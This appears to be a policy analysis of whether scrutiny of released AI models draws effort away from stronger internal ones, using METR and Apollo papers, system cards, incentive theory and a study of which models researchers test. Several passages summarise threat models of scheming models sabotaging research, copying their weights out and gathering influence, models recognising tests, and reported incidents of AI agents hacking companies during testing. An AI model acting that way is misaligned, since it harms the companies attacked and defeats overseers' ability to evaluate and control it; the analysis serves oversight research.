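# Whether oversight of weaker deployed AI models crowds out scrutiny of stronger ones

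## The claim, its terms and where it came from

Companies that build large AI models use their newest ones internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and some are never released. Most laws, safety tests, academic studies and public worry concern released models. Since early 2025, researchers have warned that unreleased models get too little scrutiny. Some people suspect this is partly because work on released models crowds out scrutiny of the stronger ones, by taking up staff, money and political attention that would otherwise go to them.

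People often conflate two claims. The first is that strong unreleased models get less scrutiny than they should. The second is that reducing scrutiny of released models would increase scrutiny of unreleased ones. A person can accept the first and reject the second. For example, an outside researcher cannot test a model that only OpenAI's staff can access, even if she stops studying a released chatbot.

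### From training to release

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, whether or not its maker has released it. The company trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. During training, engineers save copies, called snapshots, and test them. They also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, since some tests and research need a model that does not refuse. Once a snapshot is good enough to work with, staff start using it to write code, do research or produce training data for other models. After more testing, the company decides whether to release the model to everyone, to selected customers or to nobody.

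Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives dates for one such passage. Early in training, Anthropic saw that the model would probably be very capable. It feared damage to its infrastructure, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic decided against general release. On 7 April it announced access for a small group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity only. Staff had used an earlier snapshot since February, but most of the tests in the card used the final one, so most of the reported testing came after internal use began.

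Six weeks is short by some standards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before release. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model, still months from release, that had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

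The gap between companies' internal and released models exists partly because testing and polishing take time, and the next model is usually in training before the last one ships. But companies also hold models back on purpose. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that seemed stronger than its best released model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) guessed that this one might be specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors. Concern about competitors should matter more as models get better at research, since a company gains little by selling its rivals the tool that keeps it ahead of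 them. But an unreleased model brings in no sales, and Delaney and Acharya put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion in 2025. Companies therefore keep releasing strong models, and the gap can be small just after a release. Outside assessors have since tried to measure it.

"Stronger" can also describe the same model with fewer restrictions or more access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks and is available to vetted organisations. A company's own staff may use a model with even fewer restrictions and connect it to internal code and computers that customers' copies can't reach.

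### The vocabulary of scrutiny

In this report, scrutiny means effort spent finding out what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. Either the developer or outsiders can do it. The distinction matters a great deal for unreleased models, because a company may examine one closely while nobody else examines it at all. Newspaper coverage and parliamentary debate do not count as scrutiny, though they may influence it.

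Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before public release or without it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that the model must be doing real work, which excludes development, when engineers are still building it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, use a broader definition that includes any model doing privileged work inside a lab, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too. They argue that a public model with access to the training pipeline poses a different risk from the same model in a chat window. That is a good reason, but the narrower definition is more useful for comparing hidden models with visible ones. In this report, "deployed model" without an adjective always means one that customers or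 the public can use.

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that its makers learn of faults before someone else exploits them. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns against concluding much from a clean result, because red teams with little time or access often miss faults. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that the exercises tend to stop once the model produces harmful text, and rarely check what a determined person could have done with an ordinary web search. More red-teaming therefore does not always produce more knowledge, which makes the number of exercises an unreliable measure of scrutiny.

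Pre-deployment testing is safety testing before public release, though it may come well after internal use has begun. When developers release a model, they publish a system card describing the test results, risks and safeguards. They decide what to test for using a frontier safety framework, a published policy that lists dangerous capabilities and how the company will respond when they appear. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers testing whether models help people make weapons of mass destruction, describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as all tying deployment to risk thresholds.

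Most of this work is naturally done when a model is released, so a model that is never released can miss it. An entity-based assessment avoids this problem by reviewing a company on a schedule, including all the models it uses. Anthropic's risk reports partly resemble this, since each covers all the company's models at a given date, but the company is reviewing itself.

Comparing the strength of two models takes a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests with a score) into a single number per model. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and a model of capability *C* should score about

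$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(C-D)}}$$

on it. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, using the cases where several models took the same test, so a model can earn a place on the scale without having taken every test. Zero means nothing on this scale. Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Differences do mean something: since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a seven-point lead is roughly half a year of progress at that pace.

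The ECI has weaknesses as a measure of hidden models. Epoch needs at least four benchmark results to score a model, and for an unreleased model those can normally come only from the developer. A model specialised for one kind of work may score low however good it is at that work. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which uses internal results and does not match the public scores. Anthropic's AECI scores were 161.98 for Mythos 5.1 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00) and 160.73 for the earlier Claude Opus 5 (157.35 to 167.11). The intervals overlap so much that the one-point lead gives almost no information about which model is stronger.

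### METR's case against waiting for release

The worry developed in two publications in early 2025. The first, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), was published in January by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The essay criticised testing centred on a model's release as inadequate, including METR's own past work.

METR argues that testing before release suits AI less well than ordinary products, because a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, as soon as the company has it. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before sale, which makes sense because the danger falls on the buyer. The same approach would suit AI if its main risks came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

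Theft is the clearest case. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and testing before release does little to prevent that. METR notes that a company can end the risk from a model's use by withdrawing it from customers or telling staff to stop using it, but once the model has been trained, its weights can still be stolen even if nobody is using it. Employees might also misuse a strong model for ideological or practical ends, and a test that takes place after they have access comes too late. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with little guidance) might also pursue goals that nobody intended. METR's examples include sabotaging research, copying its own weights out of the company and persuading people to help it. This could happen during training, before any release test could catch it.

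METR argues that secrecy makes all of this worse, because the public bears a risk it has not heard of and cannot prepare for. For example, people who know that an unrestricted model can produce a photorealistic picture of anything can be more wary of pictures. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to protect model weights, monitor internal agents and disclose more.

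METR does not claim that pre-deployment testing crowds out other measures. It calls such testing probably necessary and asks labs to keep doing it, while describing its other recommendations as "much more neglected in comparison". It comes closest to a crowding-out claim when it advises emphasising those measures "instead of more pre-deployment testing", but that advice is about where additional effort should go. METR reasonably assumes that effort is limited, but it offers no evidence that existing testing has taken effort away from anything else.

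### Apollo's case: weaker safeguards, wider powers

Three months later Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published the longer primer by Stix and colleagues. METR had argued mainly about timing. The primer describes a series of ways an internal system might differ from the one customers get, each making the next more dangerous.

The argument starts with companies' incentives to keep their best models internal. AI research is the scarcest labour in an AI company, so a model that can do some of it may be worth more inside the company than on sale. A company that believes only one developer will win the AI race also has reason to keep its best system from competitors. Companies could then keep models internal for longer and longer, possibly for as long as the models are in use.

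Released models tend to go through several rounds of testing, and then a wide variety of people use them. An internal model may be tested less, and its makers may learn what it can do by using it. Its safeguards could also be weaker. A company can start using a model before adding safeguards, safeguards often reduce capability, and the risk to the company's reputation is smaller when only staff see the model.

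The next element is what the primer calls privileged access, meaning who can use the model and how much control they have over it. The whole company might have access, or one team, or only the leadership. Insiders may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape the model's behavior, and other AI systems may be users too. The last element is privileged application, meaning what the model is used for. It might read the company's code, write and run new code, and help train its own successor.

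The primer warns about these features in combination. Each is less alarming alone, because an unsafeguarded model can do little in a sealed test environment, and broad permissions matter less for a model that people have examined thoroughly. When the features are combined, a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could use research work to gather resources and influence later models. Or the model could do exactly what its operators want, and a small group could gain enormous power without outsiders noticing.

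The primer leaves open how much of this described real companies in 2025. It calls its comparison of internal and external systems speculative, reports no public evidence about the permissions internal systems have, and says there is no public evidence "in either direction" on whether companies use them with minimal scrutiny. It therefore gives good reason to investigate, but is weak evidence that scrutiny was low. Parts of it are also out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October. Some laws now mention internal use. Even so, Charnock and colleagues still described outside oversight as limited in April 2026.

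### Four readings of the imbalance

Apollo Research's web summary of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes "much attention" to AI's dealings with the public but a "critical blind spot" about internal systems. Delaney and Acharya write that policymakers debate chatbots and deepfakes while the real frontier advances behind closed doors. Readers could infer from such sentences that attention to public systems causes the neglect of internal ones, but the sentences don't argue for this. An imbalance in scrutiny is consistent with at least four explanations.

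The crowding-out account holds that scrutiny draws on a limited supply of people, money and political patience, and that released models use it up. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) suggests how this might happen. It finds that red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, relevant to regulatory compliance or publicly controversial. Visible models have many risks of all three kinds. But a skewed choice of targets doesn't by itself show displacement, since the money might never have appeared without the controversy. The budget response is how much total scrutiny grows when one model attracts more of it, and a large one leaves little room for crowding out. Crowding out would show up as a drop in the hours testers spend on unreleased models after a shock, such as a scandal over a released chatbot or a legal duty that applies only at release, relative to companies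 the shock did not affect.

Work on weaker models might instead help with overseeing stronger ones. Anthropic assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research with a method it had developed on earlier models, and its main system for reviewing logs of internal use runs on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Learning how reliable Opus 4.8 is therefore also helps with overseeing its successor. The carry-over is the share of work that transfers in this way. Some work doesn't transfer. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the highest human scores on many of them. This mutual-support reading becomes more plausible if the tests and safeguards that catch faults in a new internal model turn out to come from work on deployed ones, and if scrutiny of both rises together. It becomes less plausible if old tests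 keep becoming too easy for new models.

Separate neglect does not require models to compete for scrutiny. Outsiders neglect internal models because they cannot access them and often do not know they exist. Kwon and Casper point out that a released model produces user reports, independent research, press coverage and examination by competitors, whatever its maker chooses to disclose, while an internal model produces none of these. They also argue that regulators face a circular problem, since they need information for oversight but can compel it only through oversight. If outside scrutiny of internal models rises sharply as soon as companies grant access, with no matching fall in work on released models, then access was the constraint. METR's exercise in early 2026 meets the first half of that condition but provides less evidence on the second. Companies could also withdraw from it silently,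 so it is a poor guide to what happens at a company that does not want to take part.

The reverse claim is that attention to frontier models leaves weaker models under-examined, even though the weaker ones may have far more users. Anthropic says it may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a comment on the index's coverage says that frontier models get priority and smaller ones get "spottier" treatment. METR's list of evaluation reports shows nine for 2025 and two for 2026, the year of its two company-wide exercises. The drop could mean that work on stronger models is displacing scrutiny of weaker ones, although some of the work evidently moved elsewhere, since METR's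 findings on Mythos 5.1 appeared inside Anthropic's system card. The evidence for this claim would be stronger if models were tested less as they fell behind the frontier but kept their users, and if serious faults in those models went unnoticed for longer.

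## Theory: when attention to one model takes from another

Work on a released model can take testers away from a stronger internal one and still leave the stronger one better understood, because some of the work applies to both. The outcome depends on how much of the work carries over and how the testing budget changes in response. This report illustrates the arithmetic below with its own simple mathematical model and invented numbers.

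### When extra work on the weaker model does harm

Suppose a company's testers spend *w* days on a weaker, released model and *s* days on a stronger, internal one. Let *c* be the carry-over, so that a day on the weaker model is worth *c* days on the stronger one. The effective scrutiny of the stronger model is then

$$E = s + cw.$$

Now the testers spend one more day on the weaker model. If their total time is fixed, that day comes out of *s*. But the extra attention may also bring in new staff or money. Let *b* be the budget response, the number of days by which the total grows. Then *s* changes by *b* − 1, the extra day on the weaker model gives back *c*, and effective scrutiny changes by

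$$b + c - 1.$$

The extra day harms scrutiny of the stronger model only if *b* + *c* is less than 1. With a carry-over of 0.5, moving from 60 to 80 days on the weaker model works out as follows:

| Case | Days on weaker model | Days on stronger model | Effective scrutiny of stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| Fixed budget (*b* = 0) | 80 | 20 | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| Budget grows by 10 days (*b* = 0.5) | 80 | 30 | 30 + 40 = 70 |

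In the last row, the stronger model loses ten days of testers' time but no effective scrutiny. Someone who counted hours would be right to find crowding out, but it would have done no harm. A fall in the hours spent on unreleased models shows only that *b* is below 1. To show harm, one also needs to know how much of the work on the weaker model carried over to the stronger one. With the same ten-day budget increase but a *c* of 0.2, effective scrutiny would fall from 52 to 46.

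The relevant *c* is the one for the next day of work, which may be well below the average. Suppose the first 60 days went into building tests that work on any model, and the next 20 go into complaints about one chatbot's tone, which have a carry-over of only 0.1. If the budget is fixed, those 20 days reduce effective scrutiny of the stronger model from 70 to 52.

For outside researchers without access to the internal model, *s* is zero, so an extra day on a released model just adds *c*. Crowding out can therefore happen only among people who could work on either model, mostly the company's own testers, the few outside evaluators with access, and regulators' staff.

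The formula also leaves out the value of testing the weaker model for its own sake. With a fixed budget and *c* below 1, effective scrutiny of the stronger model is highest when nobody tests the weaker one, which would be a bad policy for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### What lowers the carry-over

New capabilities can make old results a poor guide. One such capability is recognising a test, which affects the tests themselves. OpenAI found that its o3 and later models reasoned more about the scenario they were in as training improved their capabilities, and notes that awareness of being tested has already influenced some alignment evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that this ability grows with model size, and that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to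 recognise the evaluation. A behavioural test that worked on a weaker model may measure only how a stronger one behaves when it suspects a test.

The same paper also cites contrary evidence. Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models state that they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so recognition alone doesn't ruin a test. Developers can also adjust a model's internal activations, which most outsiders can't do. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under test, then used such adjustments to make it behave as it did with real users. The carry-over may therefore be higher for a company's own staff, who can look inside both models, than for someone who can only send prompts to one of them.

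Differences in use also lower *c*. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reviews experiments in which an agent's skill carried over to new tasks but its safe behaviour did not. It adds theoretical results suggesting that generalising is fundamentally harder with safety requirements than without them, however well the agent meets those requirements in training. A model that behaves well when it answers customers may therefore behave worse when it launches training runs, even if it is equally competent at both. Kwon and Casper point out that internal models also change without the fixed versions that customers expect. A company can keep training one on its own code, connect it to other models, or split it into several variants. Each change makes earlier tests less informative, including tests of the internal model itself.

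Testers of a released model spend part of their time attacking its filters and checking whether the monitoring notices. That work is nearly useless for a copy that runs without either. Measurements of raw ability carry over better, since testers usually want the safeguards off for those anyway. Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI policy think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that companies often had not deployed safeguards internally, and that published evaluations might not reflect how they had used their models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents without naming one. Anthropic has confirmed that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and classifiers of the public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

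There is also direct evidence that work on small models helps with larger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and kept those that scored well on several safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so using several benchmarks seems to help gains carry over.

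This is encouraging, but it covers faults that researchers already knew how to measure. The larger models were scaled-up versions of familiar systems, with no new kind of ability that the benchmarks had missed. Chen and colleagues also studied repairs, and a repair can transfer even if the test that prompted it would not catch the next model's faults. *c* could be quite high for known failures, but it may be close to zero for faults that appear first in the stronger model.

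European rules already allow a form of carry-over in the opposite direction, from stronger models to weaker ones. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, a developer can skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on light tests of general and risk-specific ability, apart from minor increases, and must raise no materially different risk scenario. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of a model together. If the company can show that the largest is safe, it can rely on that for a smaller one with similar safeguards.

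That asymmetry makes sense, and it is a reason to test the strongest model first. Suppose a day spent testing the stronger model also gives the weaker one the equivalent of 0.9 days of scrutiny, while a day spent on the weaker model gives the stronger one only 0.5. Moving one day from the weaker model to the stronger then reduces effective scrutiny of the weaker by 0.1 days and increases that of the stronger by 0.5.

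### What raises the budget response

Incidents make companies spend more. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened safeguards for its most advanced models after its agents broke into another AI company. Mills (2026) writes in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

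Neither case measures *b*, though. The Hugging Face break-in started in an internal test, so it drew attention to strong models directly, whereas *b* describes how the total changes when attention goes to a weaker one. An investigation can also increase a company's safety spending while leaving fewer people to examine the next model, because it needs the same specialists who would otherwise run tests.

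Public pressure works best on problems that people can see. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often make real improvements once a fault in a released system becomes public, and that nothing similar happens with internal systems. The effect on *s* depends on whether the company extends the improvement to models that outsiders haven't complained about. More disclosure could help. Charnock and colleagues expect that news of internal models working with little human oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny, though a company that expects this has a reason to disclose less.

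Law can raise *b* by specifying how much effort is enough. The Commission's chapter tells companies to give evaluators adequate staff, computing power and time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. If a company hires people to meet such a duty, total scrutiny grows, but if it can't find new people, it has to move staff from other work. Under the chapter, a company that searches early for qualified outside evaluators and finds none may go ahead without them if it accounts for the extra uncertainty.

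The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter were worried about staffing at the regulator too. In July 2025 they backed a proposal to expand the AI safety unit of the EU's AI Office to 100 people, and described the market for such talent as "extremely tight". They said the office's existing staff faced urgent deadlines so constantly that nobody was assigned to watch the frontier. This is a fairly direct account of crowding out, but the office's whole load of deadlines displaced the forward-looking work, and the chairs did not say how much of that load concerned weaker models.

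Money can arrive within weeks of a scandal, but experienced evaluators take much longer to find or train. So *b* is probably lower over a few months than over a few years. The short run matters more for any one internal model, because the company may have released or replaced it before the new staff can do useful work.

### Why effort may go to the visible model

The *b* + *c* condition specifies when a shift of effort does damage, but not why a company would make such a shift. One explanation comes from a standard economic model that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to study how employers should pay people who have several duties.

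Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer cannot observe the effort. It sees a noisy measure of results on one task, and nothing on the other. It offers a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α for measured results. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with *b* and *c*, the best bonus rate is

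$$\alpha=\frac{V_1-V_2\,K_{12}/K_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(K_{11}-K_{12}^2/K_{22}\right)}.$$

Here *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *K*₁₁ and *K*₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. The worker's dislike of risk is *r*, and σ² is the noise in the measure. *K*₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes effort on the other more burdensome. In that case, the more the unmeasured task is worth, the smaller the bonus on the measured one should be, and the best bonus can even be negative. If *K*₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly.

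Holmstrom and Milgrom then take an extreme case. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. The job is worthless without some attention to detail, and the builder finds an hour spent on either equally hard. If the homeowner offers any bonus for finishing on time, however small, the builder puts all their effort into that. The best contract is therefore a flat fee with no bonus. This result depends on the assumption that the builder doesn't mind working up to a point, and within that limit will divide the time as the homeowner asks.

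An AI company judged on its releases is in a similar position. Its measured task is testing the model it is about to sell, and its unmeasured task is testing the stronger one its own engineers use, since release exposes faults to outsiders and internal use does not. If outsiders reward clean releases more strongly, by buying more or by punishing failures harder, the company has reason to move testers from the internal model to the release. This can happen even if nobody at the company thinks the internal model is safe, because the next hour of testing earns more credit when it is spent on the release.

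This application depends on strong assumptions. The main version of the model treats an hour on one task as a perfect substitute for an hour on the other, which rules out complementary tasks, as Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge. They also find that the effect depends on the kind of complementarity. If tests built for a release save staff time on the internal model, then *K*₁₂ falls and a stronger reward for release testing can increase work on both. But if the release work only produces lessons that apply to the internal model, the company's own costs don't change, and it will still shift its hours towards the release, though the lessons make that shift less harmful.

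A second assumption, that the company gains nothing for itself by examining the internal model, is too strong, because a model with access to the company's code can wreck its experiments or leak its secrets. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that people who own an asset look after it without being told to, and so can safely be given strong rewards for output. A fast-food franchisee, who owns the long-term value of the restaurant, keeps at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the hired manager of a similar company-owned restaurant typically gets no incentive pay. An AI company is like the franchisee when a fault in the model would hurt the company, and like the hired manager when it would mainly hurt others. The company will therefore probably do decent internal testing for sabotage of its own research, but weaker testing for harms to the public.

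Another remedy in the model, besides weaker rewards, is to divide the work between two people. The employer gives one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker incentives. A separate team for internal models would fit this, if the people running the release could not borrow its staff. But the result assumes that the employer can split the tasks freely, which may not be possible in testing when both teams need the same few biologists or security experts.

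### Nursing homes as a test case

American care homes for the elderly have provided some of the better tests of the multitask idea, because the government began publishing scores for some aspects of their quality and not others. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that published scores then improved while unpublished aspects of quality got worse. It found no sign that the homes had cut the staff or other resources that go into quality. The homes seem to have shifted a fixed budget towards what the public could see, which is the case of *b* near zero.

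Evidence from nursing homes suggests that a safety mission may not be enough to make a company resist this pull. Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, found that nonprofit homes shifted as much as for-profit ones towards the published measures on which they would be judged.

The timing of inspections produces a similar distortion. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that nursing homes improved in several important respects for an inspection, and that nearly all the improvement vanished as soon as it ended. A company whose main examination comes at release has the same incentive to do its best work just before that date. The ratings were still useful for ranking homes, since higher-rated homes had lower patient mortality, but they exaggerated how good all the homes were. Release tests might likewise help people compare companies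 even if they overstate the quality of each company's ordinary practice.

The analogy with nursing homes is imperfect. Nursing homes have had decades to learn what inspectors look for, and the same residents receive both the care whose quality is published and the care whose quality isn't. Testing a released model and testing an internal one can share far more work, since a good test is software that staff can run again. Shifting effort toward released models would therefore be less harmful than the similar shift was in nursing homes, though the incentive would be much the same.

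### How a weak rule can lower effort elsewhere

Scrutiny of one thing can also reduce care over another even when the two have separate budgets. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard for the second company only.

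A worked case with their equations shows the problem. Let the two companies split revenue equally, with revenue of 4 for each unit of safety and a cost equal to the square of the safety each adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit and the product reaches 2. Now the regulator requires the second company to reach 1.75. The developer can add nothing, because the second company will make up the difference by law. The developer's payoff rises from 3 to 3.5. The second company's falls from 3 to about 0.44, which is still better than abandoning the product. Final safety drops from 2 to 1.75. (In the full model the companies bargain over the split, which is held fixed here.)

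Laufer and colleagues find that this happens across a wide range of settings, and that suitable standards for both companies can avoid it and even leave both better off. Their model covers two companies and a released product, so it isn't direct evidence about internal AI models. Still, the same mechanism could operate inside one company. If engineers know that every model will be strictly tested before release, they may check it less carefully before using it themselves, trusting the later test to catch what they miss. That possibility strengthens METR's case for testing before widespread internal use. Weakening the release test would not make engineers more careful with models that never reach it.

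### Whether worries about AI help each other

Zvi Mowshowitz is more optimistic. He thinks one should normally assume that the common claim that worry about human extinction distracts from present harms such as bias, or the reverse, is false. Learning one reason to fear a technology rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller, and often makes them seem larger. He also thinks that most measures against present harms are neutral or helpful against catastrophic ones. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to make the distraction argument but has withdrawn it. He says that campaigners on AI ethics and on AI safety have benefited from each other's work, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

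Mowshowitz allows for exceptions. Political attention is sometimes limited, and hostile critics may pick out the weakest of several concerns and ignore the rest. Anyone with a fixed pool of money for reducing risks has to choose among them. Some fixes that work on today's systems will not work on stronger ones. Remedies can also conflict, particularly those for catastrophic risks. Someone who fears concentrated power may want AI spread widely, which alarms someone who fears losing control of it.

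His argument is about kinds of harm, so it has to be adapted to apply to released and unreleased models. If worries reinforce each other, a scandal over a chatbot should make people more willing to pay for scrutiny in general, which raises *b*. If most measures are neutral or helpful elsewhere, *c* is zero or more. Both claims can be true while *b* + *c* is below 1. In the neutral case *c* is zero, and public concern would have to add a full day of testing for each extra day spent on the weaker model just to leave the stronger one no worse off, which is a lot to expect.

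The exceptions fit the model fairly well. A fixed pool of money means *b* = 0, and fixes that won't scale mean a low *c*. Testers in the last weeks before a release are about as close to a fixed pool as one could find, so Mowshowitz's general rule is weakest where crowding out is most likely. Opinion research can't settle the matter, whether it supports a finite pool of worry or, like the survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi that Mowshowitz cites, counts against distraction. This is because a tester cannot examine two models in the same hour, even though a person can worry about two things at once.

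Mowshowitz also thinks some campaigns about AI ethics have made the word "safety" so unpopular in Washington that officials stop listening before anyone can explain the larger risks. If he is right, attention to visible models can shrink the total as well as divide it, and *b* is negative. In the earlier example, suppose that 20 more days on the weaker model provoke a backlash that cuts the testers' total by 5 days. The stronger model is left with 15 days, and its effective scrutiny falls from 70 to 55, which is lower than if the budget had stayed fixed.

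## Studies of published research: which models get tested

Outside researchers can test only released models, but they choose which ones, and their papers record those choices. If they mostly test weak models when stronger ones are available, secrecy explains only part of the imbalance in scrutiny.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models in thousands of papers with the best model the public could use at the time. They posted the study in May 2026 and revised it in September.

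### How far behind the tested models are

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT". They used an AI model from DeepSeek to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The main fields were medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. The search probably caught about 60% of the qualifying papers in two relevant OpenAlex topics, and the models tested in the papers it missed seemed to be no closer to the frontier.

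They left out papers that tested only in-house or unreleased models, so their "frontier" is the strongest public model. The gap between the tested models and companies' best internal models would be larger.

Each paper gets the ECI score of the strongest model tested in it. The gap is the frontier's score on the day of the test minus the paper's score, so a paper on nine old models and the best current one has a gap of zero. Researchers gave the test date in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

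Gringras and Salahshoor registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose hypotheses that fit the data. The three they planned to test formally were that papers test models weaker than the frontier, that papers test a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family is available, and that papers with negative conclusions about AI use weaker models than papers with positive ones. They also committed to reporting the trend over time, how often researchers leave out a model's settings, and how often researchers generalise to AI as a whole.

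The median gap was 10.45 points across 12,668 papers with a usable score. That is roughly ten months of progress, since the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period. It is also a little less than one model generation, since major versions in the same product line were about 12.3 points apart on average. About 17% of the papers had tested the best model available.

The first hypothesis, that the gap is greater than zero, was almost certain to be confirmed. By definition no released model beats the frontier, so the gap cannot be negative except through dating errors, and Gringras and Salahshoor concede that rejecting a gap of zero is close to a tautology. The main finding is the size of the gap, which depends heavily on the assumed test date. The median gap is 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication and 3.83 if they took place a year earlier. In the 746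 scored papers that give a test date, it is 3.52 points, or about three months of progress.

That last number has two possible explanations. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful to use current models, or the 180-day assumption may be too short, so that much of the ten-month lag is time finished tests spent waiting to be published. The study can't separate these explanations, so the lag at the time of testing may be much smaller than the headline figure.

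Vague reporting matters less. Many researchers write only "ChatGPT", which the main analysis treats as the 2023 model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Taking the date into account lowers the median to 9.01.

The gap also widened by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45), about a third as fast as the frontier rose. So researchers move to newer models, but more slowly than companies release them. The gap grew on two other scales of model ability as well.

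For the second hypothesis, Gringras and Salahshoor examined 4,014 papers whose model had a stronger sibling from the same family that was already available and had been released within 90 days of the tested model. The median paper's model trailed its sibling by 12.63 points. Every gap is positive because papers without a stronger sibling were excluded, so only the size of the gap is informative. The median is also sensitive to a one-day change in release dates. In 2,588 of these papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose recorded dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, just outside the window, and using it lowers the median to 8.54.

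The data did not support the third hypothesis. Papers with negative conclusions tested models about as strong as those in papers with positive ones (a difference of 0.29 points, with an interval that includes zero). This comparison therefore gives no evidence that some researchers find AI disappointing because they tested old models.

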